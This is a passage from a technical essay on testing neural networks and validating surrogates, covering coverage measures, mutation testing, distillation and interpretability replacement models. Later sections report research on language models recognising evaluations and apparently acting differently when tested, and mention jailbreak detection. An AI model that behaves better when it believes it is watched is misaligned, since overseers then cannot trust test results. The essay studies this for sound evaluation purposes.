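Here a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the same class, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class. If a is 2 and b is 4, the surprise, a/b, is 0.5. A larger value suggests that the input is close to another class or beyond it. Kim, Feldt and Yoo advise against this version for outputs such as steering angles, which have no classes, and the same applies to a network that outputs a distance in metres.

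To get a coverage measure, they choose an upper limit for surprise, divide the range below it into equal buckets, and calculate

surprise coverage = buckets containing at least one test / all buckets

Each test falls into only one bucket, so covering 1,000 buckets requires at least 1,000 tests. The measure needs an upper limit because surprise has no natural maximum, and extremely surprising inputs may be irrelevant. For example, a picture of a traffic sign would have a high surprise value for a classifier of animal photos, but it would be a poor test of that classifier.

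### A measure for whole layers

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, set out eight requirements for a coverage measure, among them that it describe neuron outputs without thresholds and take into account how neurons vary together. Their own measure, NLC, uses the covariance of two neurons, which is large when both vary a lot and tend to do so together. For a layer with m neurons,

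NLC of the layer = (1 / m²) · sum of |covariance(i, j)| over all pairs of neurons i and j

The sum includes each neuron paired with itself, which gives its variance, and the network's score is the sum over all layers.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that this variance-based measure does not really measure coverage, because adding tests can lower it. For example, if two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

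Yuan and colleagues avoid the drop by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with +5 and −5 come first, all four count and the score is 62.5. In the reverse order, only the first two count and the score is 100. When Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so an engineer cannot tell how much remains to be tested. In their experiments, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the other layers had little effect on the score.

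### What the experiments measured

A test set might be considered good because it finds many faults, contains varied inputs, or helps make the network more robust. Studies of neuron coverage have examined all three, and the results differ.

Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, two of which steer a car. They used adversarial attacks, algorithms that make small changes to an image so that the network gets it wrong, and added a term that spreads activity over more neurons. They then checked how coverage related to three properties in 64 sets of results:

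| Property of the test set | Strong positive relation | Negative relation |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detection (share of attacks that succeed) | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread over the possible predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

These results are strong evidence against generating tests to raise neuron coverage, but weaker evidence against using it to describe unaltered images from a real road. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't claim that neuron coverage is useless, and the faults they count are all successful attacks, not errors such as misjudging distances in ordinary rain.

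*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for earlier, more favourable results. Methods that aimed for high coverage also searched for adversarial inputs, and that search probably found the faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the two are only weakly related. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar experiment in which Yan and colleagues retrained networks on tests generated to increase coverage. Coverage rose, but the networks' quality did not.

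Surprise has better results. Kim, Feldt and Yoo used it to separate adversarial images from normal ones, almost perfectly on handwritten digits. Retraining on additional adversarial images with a wide range of surprise values improved accuracy on such images by up to 77.5%. Both findings concern adversarial images, so they are weak evidence about whether a surrogate and its original tend to disagree on surprising images.

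The newest evidence comes from language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then added either altered texts that the model still classified correctly or ones that it misclassified. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect the answer, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it.

Almost all of the increase in neuron coverage came from adding new texts, whether or not the model got them wrong. In models of the type used for chatbots, the harmless changes raised neuron boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and the harmful ones by 22.1. The second figure should have been much higher if coverage reflected errors. The gap was larger for plain neuron coverage with a high threshold, at 1.9 points against 4.1. Ren and colleagues put the average extra coverage from errors at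 only 0.32%.

The measures did better on diversity. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with sets made from many altered copies of a few texts. Ranking the sets by coverage gave the expected order in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for text generation. Coverage also correctly indicated which sets had a better balance of classes in 30 of 33 cases.

Yuan and colleagues had used the same kind of comparison for images, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues dispute its premise. The latter group found that noisy copies of 100 images, even randomly chosen ones, could produce nearly the same spread of neuron outputs as the full test set. Whether the copies are less diverse therefore depends on whether one compares scenes or neuron outputs. For a surrogate of a brake, the scenes matter more, since thousands of noisy copies of 100 daytime scenes still include no night scenes.

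Neuron activity can also help to recognise unusual inputs. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that neuron activity differs clearly between normal queries and jailbreaks (queries meant to get around a model's safety rules), and that a detector based on this difference was right 93.61% of the time. This result supports using neuron activity for monitoring, but doesn't show that a test set with high coverage is complete.

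None of these experiments compared an original component with its surrogate. An engineer can reasonably treat low neuron coverage as a hint that the tests lack variety, but high coverage is hardly any evidence that the tests have found where the surrogate differs from the original.

### Combinations of conditions

Engineers can also measure coverage by counting situations instead of neurons. In combinatorial testing, they list the conditions that may affect the system and count how many combinations of their values the tests include. Covering every full combination quickly becomes impossible as conditions are added, so they usually count combinations of two or three conditions at a time.

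The emergency brake might be tested under five yes-or-no conditions: rain, darkness, low sun, a dirty lens and a dark car ahead. These form 10 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, such as rain with a clean lens, for a total of 40 two-way combinations. If the tests include 34 of them, the two-way coverage is 85%.

The six missing combinations are more useful than the percentage. If low sun with a dirty lens is missing, the engineer knows to add that scene. Another missing combination may be darkness with low sun, which cannot occur. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations that are covered, so the correct figure would then be 34/39, or 87%.

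Every test contains 10 of the two-way combinations, one for each pair of conditions. If all 40 were possible, six well-chosen tests could cover them, while testing every combination of all five conditions takes 32. *TestifAI* (2026) calls such a compact set a covering array and states the assumption behind it, that most failures involve only a few conditions at once.

*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites evidence that failures in conventional software usually depend on a combination of only a few conditions. There is less evidence for neural networks. Kuhn and colleagues quote accounts of two accidents involving automated cars. The first involved two conditions, a white truck and a bright sky, which together caused a camera to miss the truck. The second involved three, the car's shifting angle, the rain and the direction of the sun, which together caused sensors to miss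 signs, lane markings and pedestrians. Six tests can cover every two-way combination of five yes-or-no conditions, but they can include at most 60 of the 80 three-way combinations. A test set with perfect two-way coverage could therefore miss the second kind of accident.

Conditions such as rain and speed vary continuously, so engineers have to divide them into ranges before they can count what the tests cover, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes. Dividing them this way can hide a failure boundary. If one range spans rain settings from 20 to 40, a test at 22 is enough to mark the whole range as covered, even if the distance network's error jumps at 25.

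An engineer can make the measure stricter by counting a combination only if at least one run with it ended close to the failure boundary, say within 0.5 m. If the tests include 34 of the 40 combinations but only 9 of those have such a run, the stricter coverage is 22.5%. This number is probably more informative for comparing a surrogate with its original, because a discrepancy of ordinary size can reverse the verdict only in close runs. A boundary search can supply close runs for the combinations that lack them.

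The same counting works for two data sets. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* describes a set-difference version, which gives the share of combinations in one set that are absent from another:

set difference = combinations in A but not in B / combinations in A

Suppose the recorded conditions of real journeys contain 36 combinations, and 4 are missing from the data used to fit a surrogate. The difference in coverage is 4/36, or 11%. The surrogate has to extrapolate for those four combinations, so they are good places to run the original component too.

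### Coverage of a learned input distribution

A list of conditions contains only what someone thought to put on it. Input distribution coverage tries to learn the list from data. *TEASMA* (2023) describes how it works:

1. Train a variational autoencoder to compress each image into a few numbers. Ideally, each number stands for one feature, such as brightness.
2. Divide the range of each number into sections.
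3. Compress the test images and note which section each number falls into.
4. Count the combinations of sections that occur, two or three numbers at a time, as for the weather conditions.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection, unlike most neuron-based measures. Its main limitation is that it only works for images like the autoencoder's training images. If the training set contains no heavy rain, a test in heavy rain falls outside the measured space and cannot raise the coverage. The score can then reach 100% without any out-of-spec tests. Neuron-based measures at least register out-of-spec inputs.

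The learned numbers may also have no clear physical meaning, so an engineer who finds an untested combination of values for the third and seventh numbers may not know what scene to film. The autoencoder can instead generate an image for the missing combination, and a method called CIT4DNN selects test cases from the learned space in this way. But *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) warns that such methods often struggle to keep generated inputs meaningful. If the surrogate is also an image generator trained on the same pictures, it may lack the same scenes as the autoencoder, and the coverage measure will not show that they are missing.

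### Altered networks as defects

Mutation testing is the nearest equivalent to defect coverage in electronics. Engineers make many altered versions of a network, called mutants, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect. A test set detects a mutant if the mutant's results differ enough from those of the original network. Training involves chance, so two networks trained the same way already give slightly different results. A mutant that requires retraining should therefore count as detected only if its results differ by more than this variation.

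Kim, Humbatova and colleagues used DeepCrime, a tool that inserts mistakes developers commonly make, to create 101 altered versions of an image classifier. The ordinary test images detected 44 of them. A second set of images, adversarially changed to be closer to the decision boundary without changing the network's answers, detected 46. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such a set should score lower than ordinary images because it contains no errors. The difference of two is too small to show that the second set is better, but it does not support the assumption that it is worse.

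It is uncertain how closely such alterations resemble real faults. Developers make mistakes in model code and choose bad training settings, and inserting such errors is more realistic than changing weights at random. But the emergency brake failed in heavy rain because its training data contained none, not because of a coding error. An engineer could imitate that kind of fault by removing all images with low sun from the training set and retraining. The result would depend on how many images were removed, just as the coverage of a circuit test depends on the resistance chosen for a short.

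A mutation score is best read as the share of the particular artificial faults used that the tests detect, not as an estimate of the share of all faults. To find out whether the score also reflects real faults, researchers would have to check whether the tests that detect artificial faults also detect real ones. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues say that a comprehensive collection of real faults in networks is still missing, and they regard artificial faults as a workable substitute until there is one.

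The totals of 44 and 46 also don't show whether the two test sets detected the same versions. The overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 44 versions.

### Equal coverage, different verdicts

This matters when an engineer uses a defect score to validate a surrogate. Suppose an engineer makes 100 altered versions of the brake's distance network. The same tests run on each version twice, once with the simulator's own images and once with an image generator as the surrogate camera. With the original images, the tests detect 80 defects. With the surrogate, they detect 70 of those and 10 others:

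| | Detected with the surrogate | Missed with the surrogate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detected with the original** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Missed with the original** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Both coverages are 80%, but the verdicts differ on 20 of the 100 defects. With two scores of 80%, the number of differing verdicts could be anywhere from 0 to 40, so the scores alone are weak evidence of the surrogate's accuracy.

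Chance could produce much of the 80% agreement. If the surrogate detected a random 80 of the 100 defects, the two would still agree on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

An engineer who used the surrogate run to improve the tests would look at the 20 defects it missed. Ten of those need no work, because the tests detect them with the original images. The engineer would also overlook half of the 20 defects that the tests really miss, because the surrogate run wrongly counted those ten as detected.

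Comparing the verdicts defect by defect fixes this. Comparing all 100 would mean running the original on every one, which the surrogate is meant to avoid, but a random sample is enough for an estimate. If the verdicts match on all 50 defects drawn at random from a long list, the engineer can be 95% confident that they differ on fewer than about 6% of the list.

### What carries over from surrogate to original

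Coverage of conditions is the same for the surrogate and the original because it describes the tests, not the system under test. A set of scenes that includes 34 of 40 combinations of conditions does so whichever system the engineer runs it on. Coverage of a learned input distribution is also the same, provided that each test has an image and the engineer uses the same autoencoder for both.

The coverage figure can still make the surrogate look better tested than it is. Suppose the surrogate's only inputs, apart from distance and speed, are rain, darkness and the dirty lens. Those three conditions account for 12 of the 40 combinations. The other 28 involve low sun or the colour of the car ahead, which cannot affect the surrogate's output, so running the surrogate on them adds no information. It is especially worthwhile to run the original on these 28, because a cause missing from the surrogate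 would show up there as a discrepancy between the two.

Neuron coverage measured on the surrogate doesn't show which neurons of the original component the same tests would activate, because the two don't share neurons. The score may also become invalid when developers update the component. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) notes that measures tied to a network's structure are resource-intensive when developers retrain often, and recommends combining them with measures that don't depend on the implementation.

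One exception is a surrogate that replaces only the camera, because the real network stays in the loop and its neurons are the same in both runs. The engineer can then compare, neuron by neuron, the network's responses to a generated image and to the simulator's image of the same scene. This also detects differences that coverage doesn't show, such as when two images each activate 60% of the neurons, but not the same ones.

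Testers can compare surprise in the same setting, since the same network produces traces for the generated and simulated images. If the generated images of low sun are much less surprising than the simulated ones, the generator has probably made them too similar to its ordinary images.

Defect-based coverage measured with a surrogate holds for the original system only to the extent that the individual test verdicts do. It works best when the defects are in a part that the surrogate doesn't replace. If the surrogate replaces the altered network, the engineer has to collect new data from each altered version and fit a new surrogate to it. A defect may then disappear because the new surrogate is too coarse to reproduce it.

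## Where neural networks stop behaving like engineered circuits

Mutation testing treats a network like a circuit with a damaged part. Infineon's fault-aware circuit model suggests going further and building the surrogates the same way too. Whether that works depends on how much networks have in common with circuits. The case for transferring the practice needs six premises:

1. Every port of a component, meaning every point where signals enter or leave, has a numerical specification.
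2. The component has few inputs.
3. Small changes in an input have small effects on the output.
4. Engineers can list the possible defects.
5. Blocks influence each other only through their ports.
6. A component behaves the same on the test bench as in use.

If all six premises were true, an engineer could sample the inputs of one block at a time, fit a surrogate that is accurate between the samples, and rely on it wherever the block is used. Circuits satisfy most of the premises fairly well, but neural networks satisfy only some, and which ones they satisfy varies a lot from network to network.

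### Numbers at every port

The specification of the inverter in Infineon's patent gives voltages for both inputs, and a tester can measure them. Connections deep inside a chip may have no written limits, but simulating the undamaged chip will give the voltages that normally occur there.

Nobody can state a distance network's input conditions in terms of pixels, so only its output has a clear numerical specification. An engineer can therefore place the requirement on the output, as the contract for the brake's distance estimates does. Checking the contract still requires the true distance for every test image.

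This workaround is weaker for a language model that writes free text. Another model can grade the answers numerically, but the grader's mistakes then become part of the specification. Studying the inside of the model doesn't supply the missing requirement either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, points out that understanding how a model refuses requests does not indicate what the model should value.

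### Few inputs and small effects

These two premises together explain why a surrogate can be trusted between its test points. Suppose a change of one unit in the input changes the component's output by at most K and the surrogate's output by at most M. For any input x and the nearest tested input t,

size of discrepancy at x ≤ size of discrepancy at t + (K + M) · distance from x to t

Suppose rain is the only input, K and M are both 0.1 m per point on the rain scale, and the engineer tests every second point. Every input is then within one point of a test, so the discrepancy at any input is at most 0.2 m larger than at the nearest test.

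The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does in the circuit grids. With only ten values for each of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 greyscale image, there are 10¹⁰²⁴ combinations.

Most circuit blocks have few enough inputs for this to work. Some respond sharply in places, as an inverter does when its output drops steeply near its switching point, but the designer knows roughly where that point is and can put extra samples there.

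In a network, the steep places can be almost anywhere. Adversarial attacks exploit them, and they work partly because many tiny changes to an image can add up. An attacker who controls only two voltages doesn't have enough inputs to do this. Suppose a neuron multiplies each of 1,024 pixels by a weight of either 0.5 or −0.5 and adds the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by 5.1. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel out, and the sum typically changes by only 0.16. An engineer who tests with random noise may therefore conclude that the network is insensitive to small changes, even though a different change of the same size would be far more damaging.

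Developers can train the network to be less sensitive by adding the worst small alterations they can find to the training images, or by capping how much each layer can amplify a change. If each of ten layers can double a change, the whole network could multiply it by 1,024, but if no layer can amplify it, neither can the network. Capping the layers provides a value for K that holds for every image, while training on altered images only makes the known attacks less effective.

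A strict cap on sensitivity can keep a network from estimating distance well, because the network must respond strongly to small changes in the image. Suppose a black car, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, stands in front of a white background, and a 32-by-32-pixel camera has a 90-degree field of view. The car covers about 0.28 of a pixel at 50 m and about 0.27 at 51 m. A network that judges distance by the car's size has to treat that difference of 0.01 as one metre, so changing the pixel's brightness by 0.1 can shift its estimate by roughly 10 m. At 5 m the car covers almost 28 pixels and the problem largely disappears. A cap that rules out such shifts at long range would also leave the network unable to tell 50 m from 60 m by size alone.

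Images have too many pixels for tests to cover the possible inputs, so engineers usually describe the scene by a few quantities, such as distance, speed and rain. The inequality then applies to a space that they can cover with tests. But the network still receives the image, and its estimates can vary with things the description omits. A short description therefore works well for ordinary driving conditions but poorly for deliberate attacks, because the alterations in an adversarial image usually don't correspond to any of the listed quantities.

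### Copying one network with another

A surrogate can fail even when the engineer has plenty of data and a large enough model. The clearest evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which developers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, gave teacher and student the same architecture, so that a perfect copy was certainly possible. They measured how often the two chose the same label:

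| Networks and task | Images used for the comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | New | Over 99% |
| ResNet-56, photos in 100 classes | New | Under 80% |
| ResNet-20, same photos, 300 passes through the data | The student's own training images | 79% |
| ResNet-20, same photos, 5,000 passes | The student's own training images | 83% |

The ResNet-20 student often disagreed with its teacher even on the images it had trained on, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the disagreement. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, the student still ended up far from the teacher, but at 37.5%, agreement rose to almost 100%. This shows that a good solution existed but training from random weights did not find it. Engineers can rarely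 use this method because it requires a surrogate as large as the component.

Enough capacity and data don't guarantee a match for a surrogate that outputs metres either. The percentages don't apply to it, because they come from a task with 100 classes, where many photos are close calls and a small difference in the scores can change the label.

Agreement can also overstate how well one network has copied another. If a component is right on 95% of images, any other network that is right on 75% must agree with it on at least 70%, even without being trained to copy it. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained control students on a different teacher. These often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did. The same control would work for surrogates. A tester would fit a second surrogate to a different component for the same task, then measure how much more closely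 the first surrogate matches the original component than the second does.

Developers usually distil a network to get a small model that performs well, not one that faithfully reproduces the original. A student that corrects its teacher's mistakes performs better, but it is a worse surrogate because it no longer behaves as the teacher does. In the experiments with a single ResNet-56 teacher, students that matched the teacher less closely were more accurate. A later study of language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), found only a weak correlation between how closely a student agrees with its teacher and how well it performs.

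Students pick up some of their teacher's weaknesses. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), adversarial images made to fool a ResNet-50 fooled its smaller students more often than they fooled a similar network trained independently, even when the students were no more accurate than that network. This weakly supports looking for attacks on a surrogate and replaying them on the original, although the experiment only tested transfer from teacher to student.

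Researchers sometimes simplify the original network instead of training a new one. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, then simplified the attention mechanism, which determines how much the network draws on each earlier position in the text. In one version, they kept only four of the directions in which its internal values vary. On bracket patterns like those in the training data, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often differed from it.

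Another simplification made the network attend to a single earlier position. This version matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. If the requirement is to choose the correct bracket, the first simplification causes false alarms and the second can cause false-safe errors, so an engineer can't assume that a simplified model will err on the side of caution.

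The same researchers trained larger networks on Java code and simplified one attention unit at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The match was no worse on Java code with deeper nesting, so not every kind of unfamiliar input weakens it. The largest gaps appeared where the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one unit left 75% of those predictions unchanged in Java and as few as 61% in another language.

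A likely reason is that simplification keeps whatever varies most, which isn't always what matters. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) includes a small demonstration with a network that had learned both an easy and a hard feature of its inputs. When simplified to two directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to beat chance on the hard feature. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar data when fitting the simplification could close some of the gaps. They used small networks and simplified only one part at a time, so simplifying a whole network could cause larger gaps.

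### Listing the possible defects

Circuit engineers can use a wiring diagram to list every short and open that physical damage could cause, but the list leaves out combinations of small production variations.

A network that overestimates distances in heavy rain has no broken part, since each of its weights is exactly what training produced. Damage to individual parts is a poor guide to how networks fail, even though an engineer could list every weight as a possible defect. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a critical essay, notes that models often keep much of their overall behaviour even when someone removes entire layers.

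Engineers can instead list causes outside the network, such as low sun, a frozen camera, or a type of vehicle missing from the training data. This list is useful for testing a surrogate, and mutation tools can add common developer mistakes. But while a circuit engineer can find an overlooked short between two terminals by rechecking the circuit diagram, a brake engineer has no similar diagram to reveal an overlooked cause such as glare or show when the list is complete.

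### Interactions outside the ports, and the other meaning of "circuit"

Circuit blocks sometimes affect each other in ways that block diagrams don't show. One block may heat its neighbour or pull down a shared supply voltage. Engineers can account for this by adding temperature and supply voltage as inputs to the surrogate, as Infineon's patent allows.

The premise also holds reasonably well between the parts of the emergency brake. The distance network influences the controller only through its estimate, and the controller influences the next image only through the car's movement. The premise fails inside the distance network, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and the network may spread a single concept over many neurons, so there are no obvious blocks to replace one by one.

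Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain networks through their internal computations, look for such blocks anyway. They use "circuit" to mean a subnetwork, identified after training, whose connected parts together perform a task. Nobody designed this circuit or wrote a data sheet for it, and the rest of the network may do part of the same task.

Researchers often build a surrogate of their own to find these circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, calls it a replacement model. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or parts of words), and feed-forward layers, which process it. The replacement model keeps the attention layers but replaces the feed-forward ones with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce their outputs using a large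 stock of units called features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "say a word for a game". For an 18-layer language model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active for each token.

This replacement model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 98.7% for a small model with 0.6 billion weights, but on a narrow set of prompts about one kind of task, so the difference between the two figures is not a measure of progress.

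To study one prompt closely, the researchers add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's, and fix the attention pattern. The result reproduces the original exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stresses that it does so "only on the given input". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this to the error terms, which absorb whatever the transcoder misses. An engineer could make any surrogate match its original on a measured input by adding the discrepancy to its output.

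A better test is to make the same change to the original model and its surrogate, then compare the effects. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. They also measured the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to unexplained error terms. For a newer transcoder in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), this share is 0.617 on prompts similar to its training data, which leaves more than a third unexplained.

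On unfamiliar prompts, the unexplained share can be much larger. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, someone asks in scrambled capitals for a program that searches for passwords, and the original model refuses. For the scrambled words, the replacement model consists almost entirely of error terms, so researchers can't trace where the refusal comes from. A safety engineer would particularly want an explanation for a prompt like this.

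An AI Frontiers essay argues that this whole line of research is misguided because large networks are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody predicts by following molecules. It adds that a short explanation of a model that takes up terabytes must leave out rare cases, which is where the risks often are. As evidence of a disappointing record, the essay cites Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a related method, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

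Defenders can answer part of this criticism. A replacement model with millions of features holds much more detail than a one-paragraph summary, and researchers can check individual findings by perturbing the original model. Barez and colleagues cite cases where researchers used models' internal activity to detect a hidden harmful behaviour that ordinary tests had missed. They expect such methods to remain indispensable in the near term, though only as one safeguard among several.

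On the question that matters for surrogates, the two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Barez and colleagues themselves warn that finding no mechanism for deception in a replacement model does not mean the original has none, because two networks can produce the same output by different internal steps. If researchers find a suspicious mechanism in the replacement model, they can test for it in the original. If they find nothing, they have no comparable test, just as an engineer has no particular reason to re-check a case that a surrogate predicts will pass. The critics' doubts about rare cases therefore weigh heavily against claims that a mechanism is absent, but much less against using replacement models to identify mechanisms to test for.

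### Behaviour on the test bench

A circuit may be cooler on a test bench than in a product, or connected to different wiring. Engineers can measure these differences and adjust the bench. The voltages do not indicate whether they come from a tester or a neighbouring block.

Images carry more information, and a distance network may respond differently to simulated images because their shadows or textures differ from those in real ones. This is an ordinary change of input, and engineers can measure its effect by comparing simulated images with real ones.

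Language models can recognise an evaluation and behave differently because of it, which is harder to correct for. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The probability that a model rated a random evaluation as more likely to be an evaluation than a random real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

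Some of the models' apparent skill at recognising tests depends on the method. Which model had produced the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed, because some models' answers look more natural than others'. Questions that worked well for one model worked badly for another. Li and colleagues also measure only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model that can do so may not think about it otherwise, or may not act on it.

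A model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could distinguish evaluation prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

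Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which researchers inserted thoughts about being evaluated into a model's reasoning or removed them, and the rate of covert actions changed.

Suppose an engineer fits a surrogate to evaluation data to predict whether a language model will break a rule. In this hypothetical case, the model breaks the rule in 4% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 12.5% of tests, the measured violation rate is 3.5%. If a newer version recognises 45.5%, the measured rate is 2.2%, although its behaviour in real use has not changed. A surrogate could reproduce the 2.2% exactly and pass every check on held-out evaluation data, yet predict only about half of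 the violations in real use.

More evaluation data would not help, because all of it is missing the same cause. A conformal bound would not help either, because calibration runs and real conversations no longer come from the same distribution. Even the direction of the error is uncertain. Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave worse in a test if it detects that it is in a simulation, where its actions have no consequences.

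The obvious remedy is to include data from real use. Where privacy or risk prevents that, developers can take a real conversation, remove the last answers and have the new model rewrite them. Li and colleagues found that traces of the earlier model remained even after nine messages had been replaced, so this method makes a test more realistic, but the test can still be distinguished from real use. They recommend reporting how recognisable an evaluation is alongside its results. It would be equally sensible to report this for a surrogate built on those results.

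### Retraining

Once a chip design is in production, its blocks stay the same until the next revision, apart from variations that engineers can simulate. But developers may retrain a neural network every few weeks without changing the speeds and rain settings promised in its specification, so engineers can't tell from the specification that the surrogate is out of date.

Average accuracy may not reveal the change either. The old and new versions of a distance network could both be off by 0.56 m on average, with the old one overestimating the distance to dark cars and the new one overestimating the distance to white trucks. A surrogate of the old version would still have the right average error, but it would predict the wrong collisions for the new version. The distillation experiments make such a change plausible, because they show that even a student trained to imitate a network can disagree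 with it on a fifth of new photos. Two versions trained without any attempt to match may well differ on many individual inputs.

Training can also change how a model responds to tests. During training, the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated rose from 20% to 80%, according to an Anthropic report cited by Li and colleagues. A surrogate fitted to an early version would have missed most of that change.

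An engineer can reduce the risk by tying each surrogate to one exact set of weights and repeating the calibration runs after every update. If the new error bound is larger than the old one, the surrogate needs refitting. Refitting is manageable for a small surrogate but takes a lot of compute for a replacement model. Barez and colleagues estimate that training cross-layer transcoders for a language model with 9 billion weights takes thousands of GPU hours.

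### Where the analogy holds best

A small network with a few numerical inputs, fixed weights and no memory is the component most like a circuit block. The emergency brake's controller is close to this. Its two inputs, estimated distance and speed, have units and limits, and so does its output, the braking force. The two inputs contain hardly any information about whether the car is in a test, and an attacker can alter very little in them. The controller's output may still jump, as an inverter's does, but an engineer can find the jumps by sampling more densely.

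Testing the controller directly is practical mainly because it has only two inputs. A grid with steps of 0.1 m from 0 to 60 m and 0.1 m/s from 0 to 30 m/s has about 181,000 points, and running the actual controller on all of them takes about 12 minutes at 4 milliseconds each. A grid this fine also makes a list of defects less necessary, because it exposes wrong outputs whatever caused them.

This also means the engineer may not need a surrogate. One is still useful if the supplier won't share the network or the verification tool cannot process it. A surrogate would save far more work for the distance network, but there the circuit method applies only after someone has reduced the scene to a few quantities, and only as far as those quantities determine what the network does.
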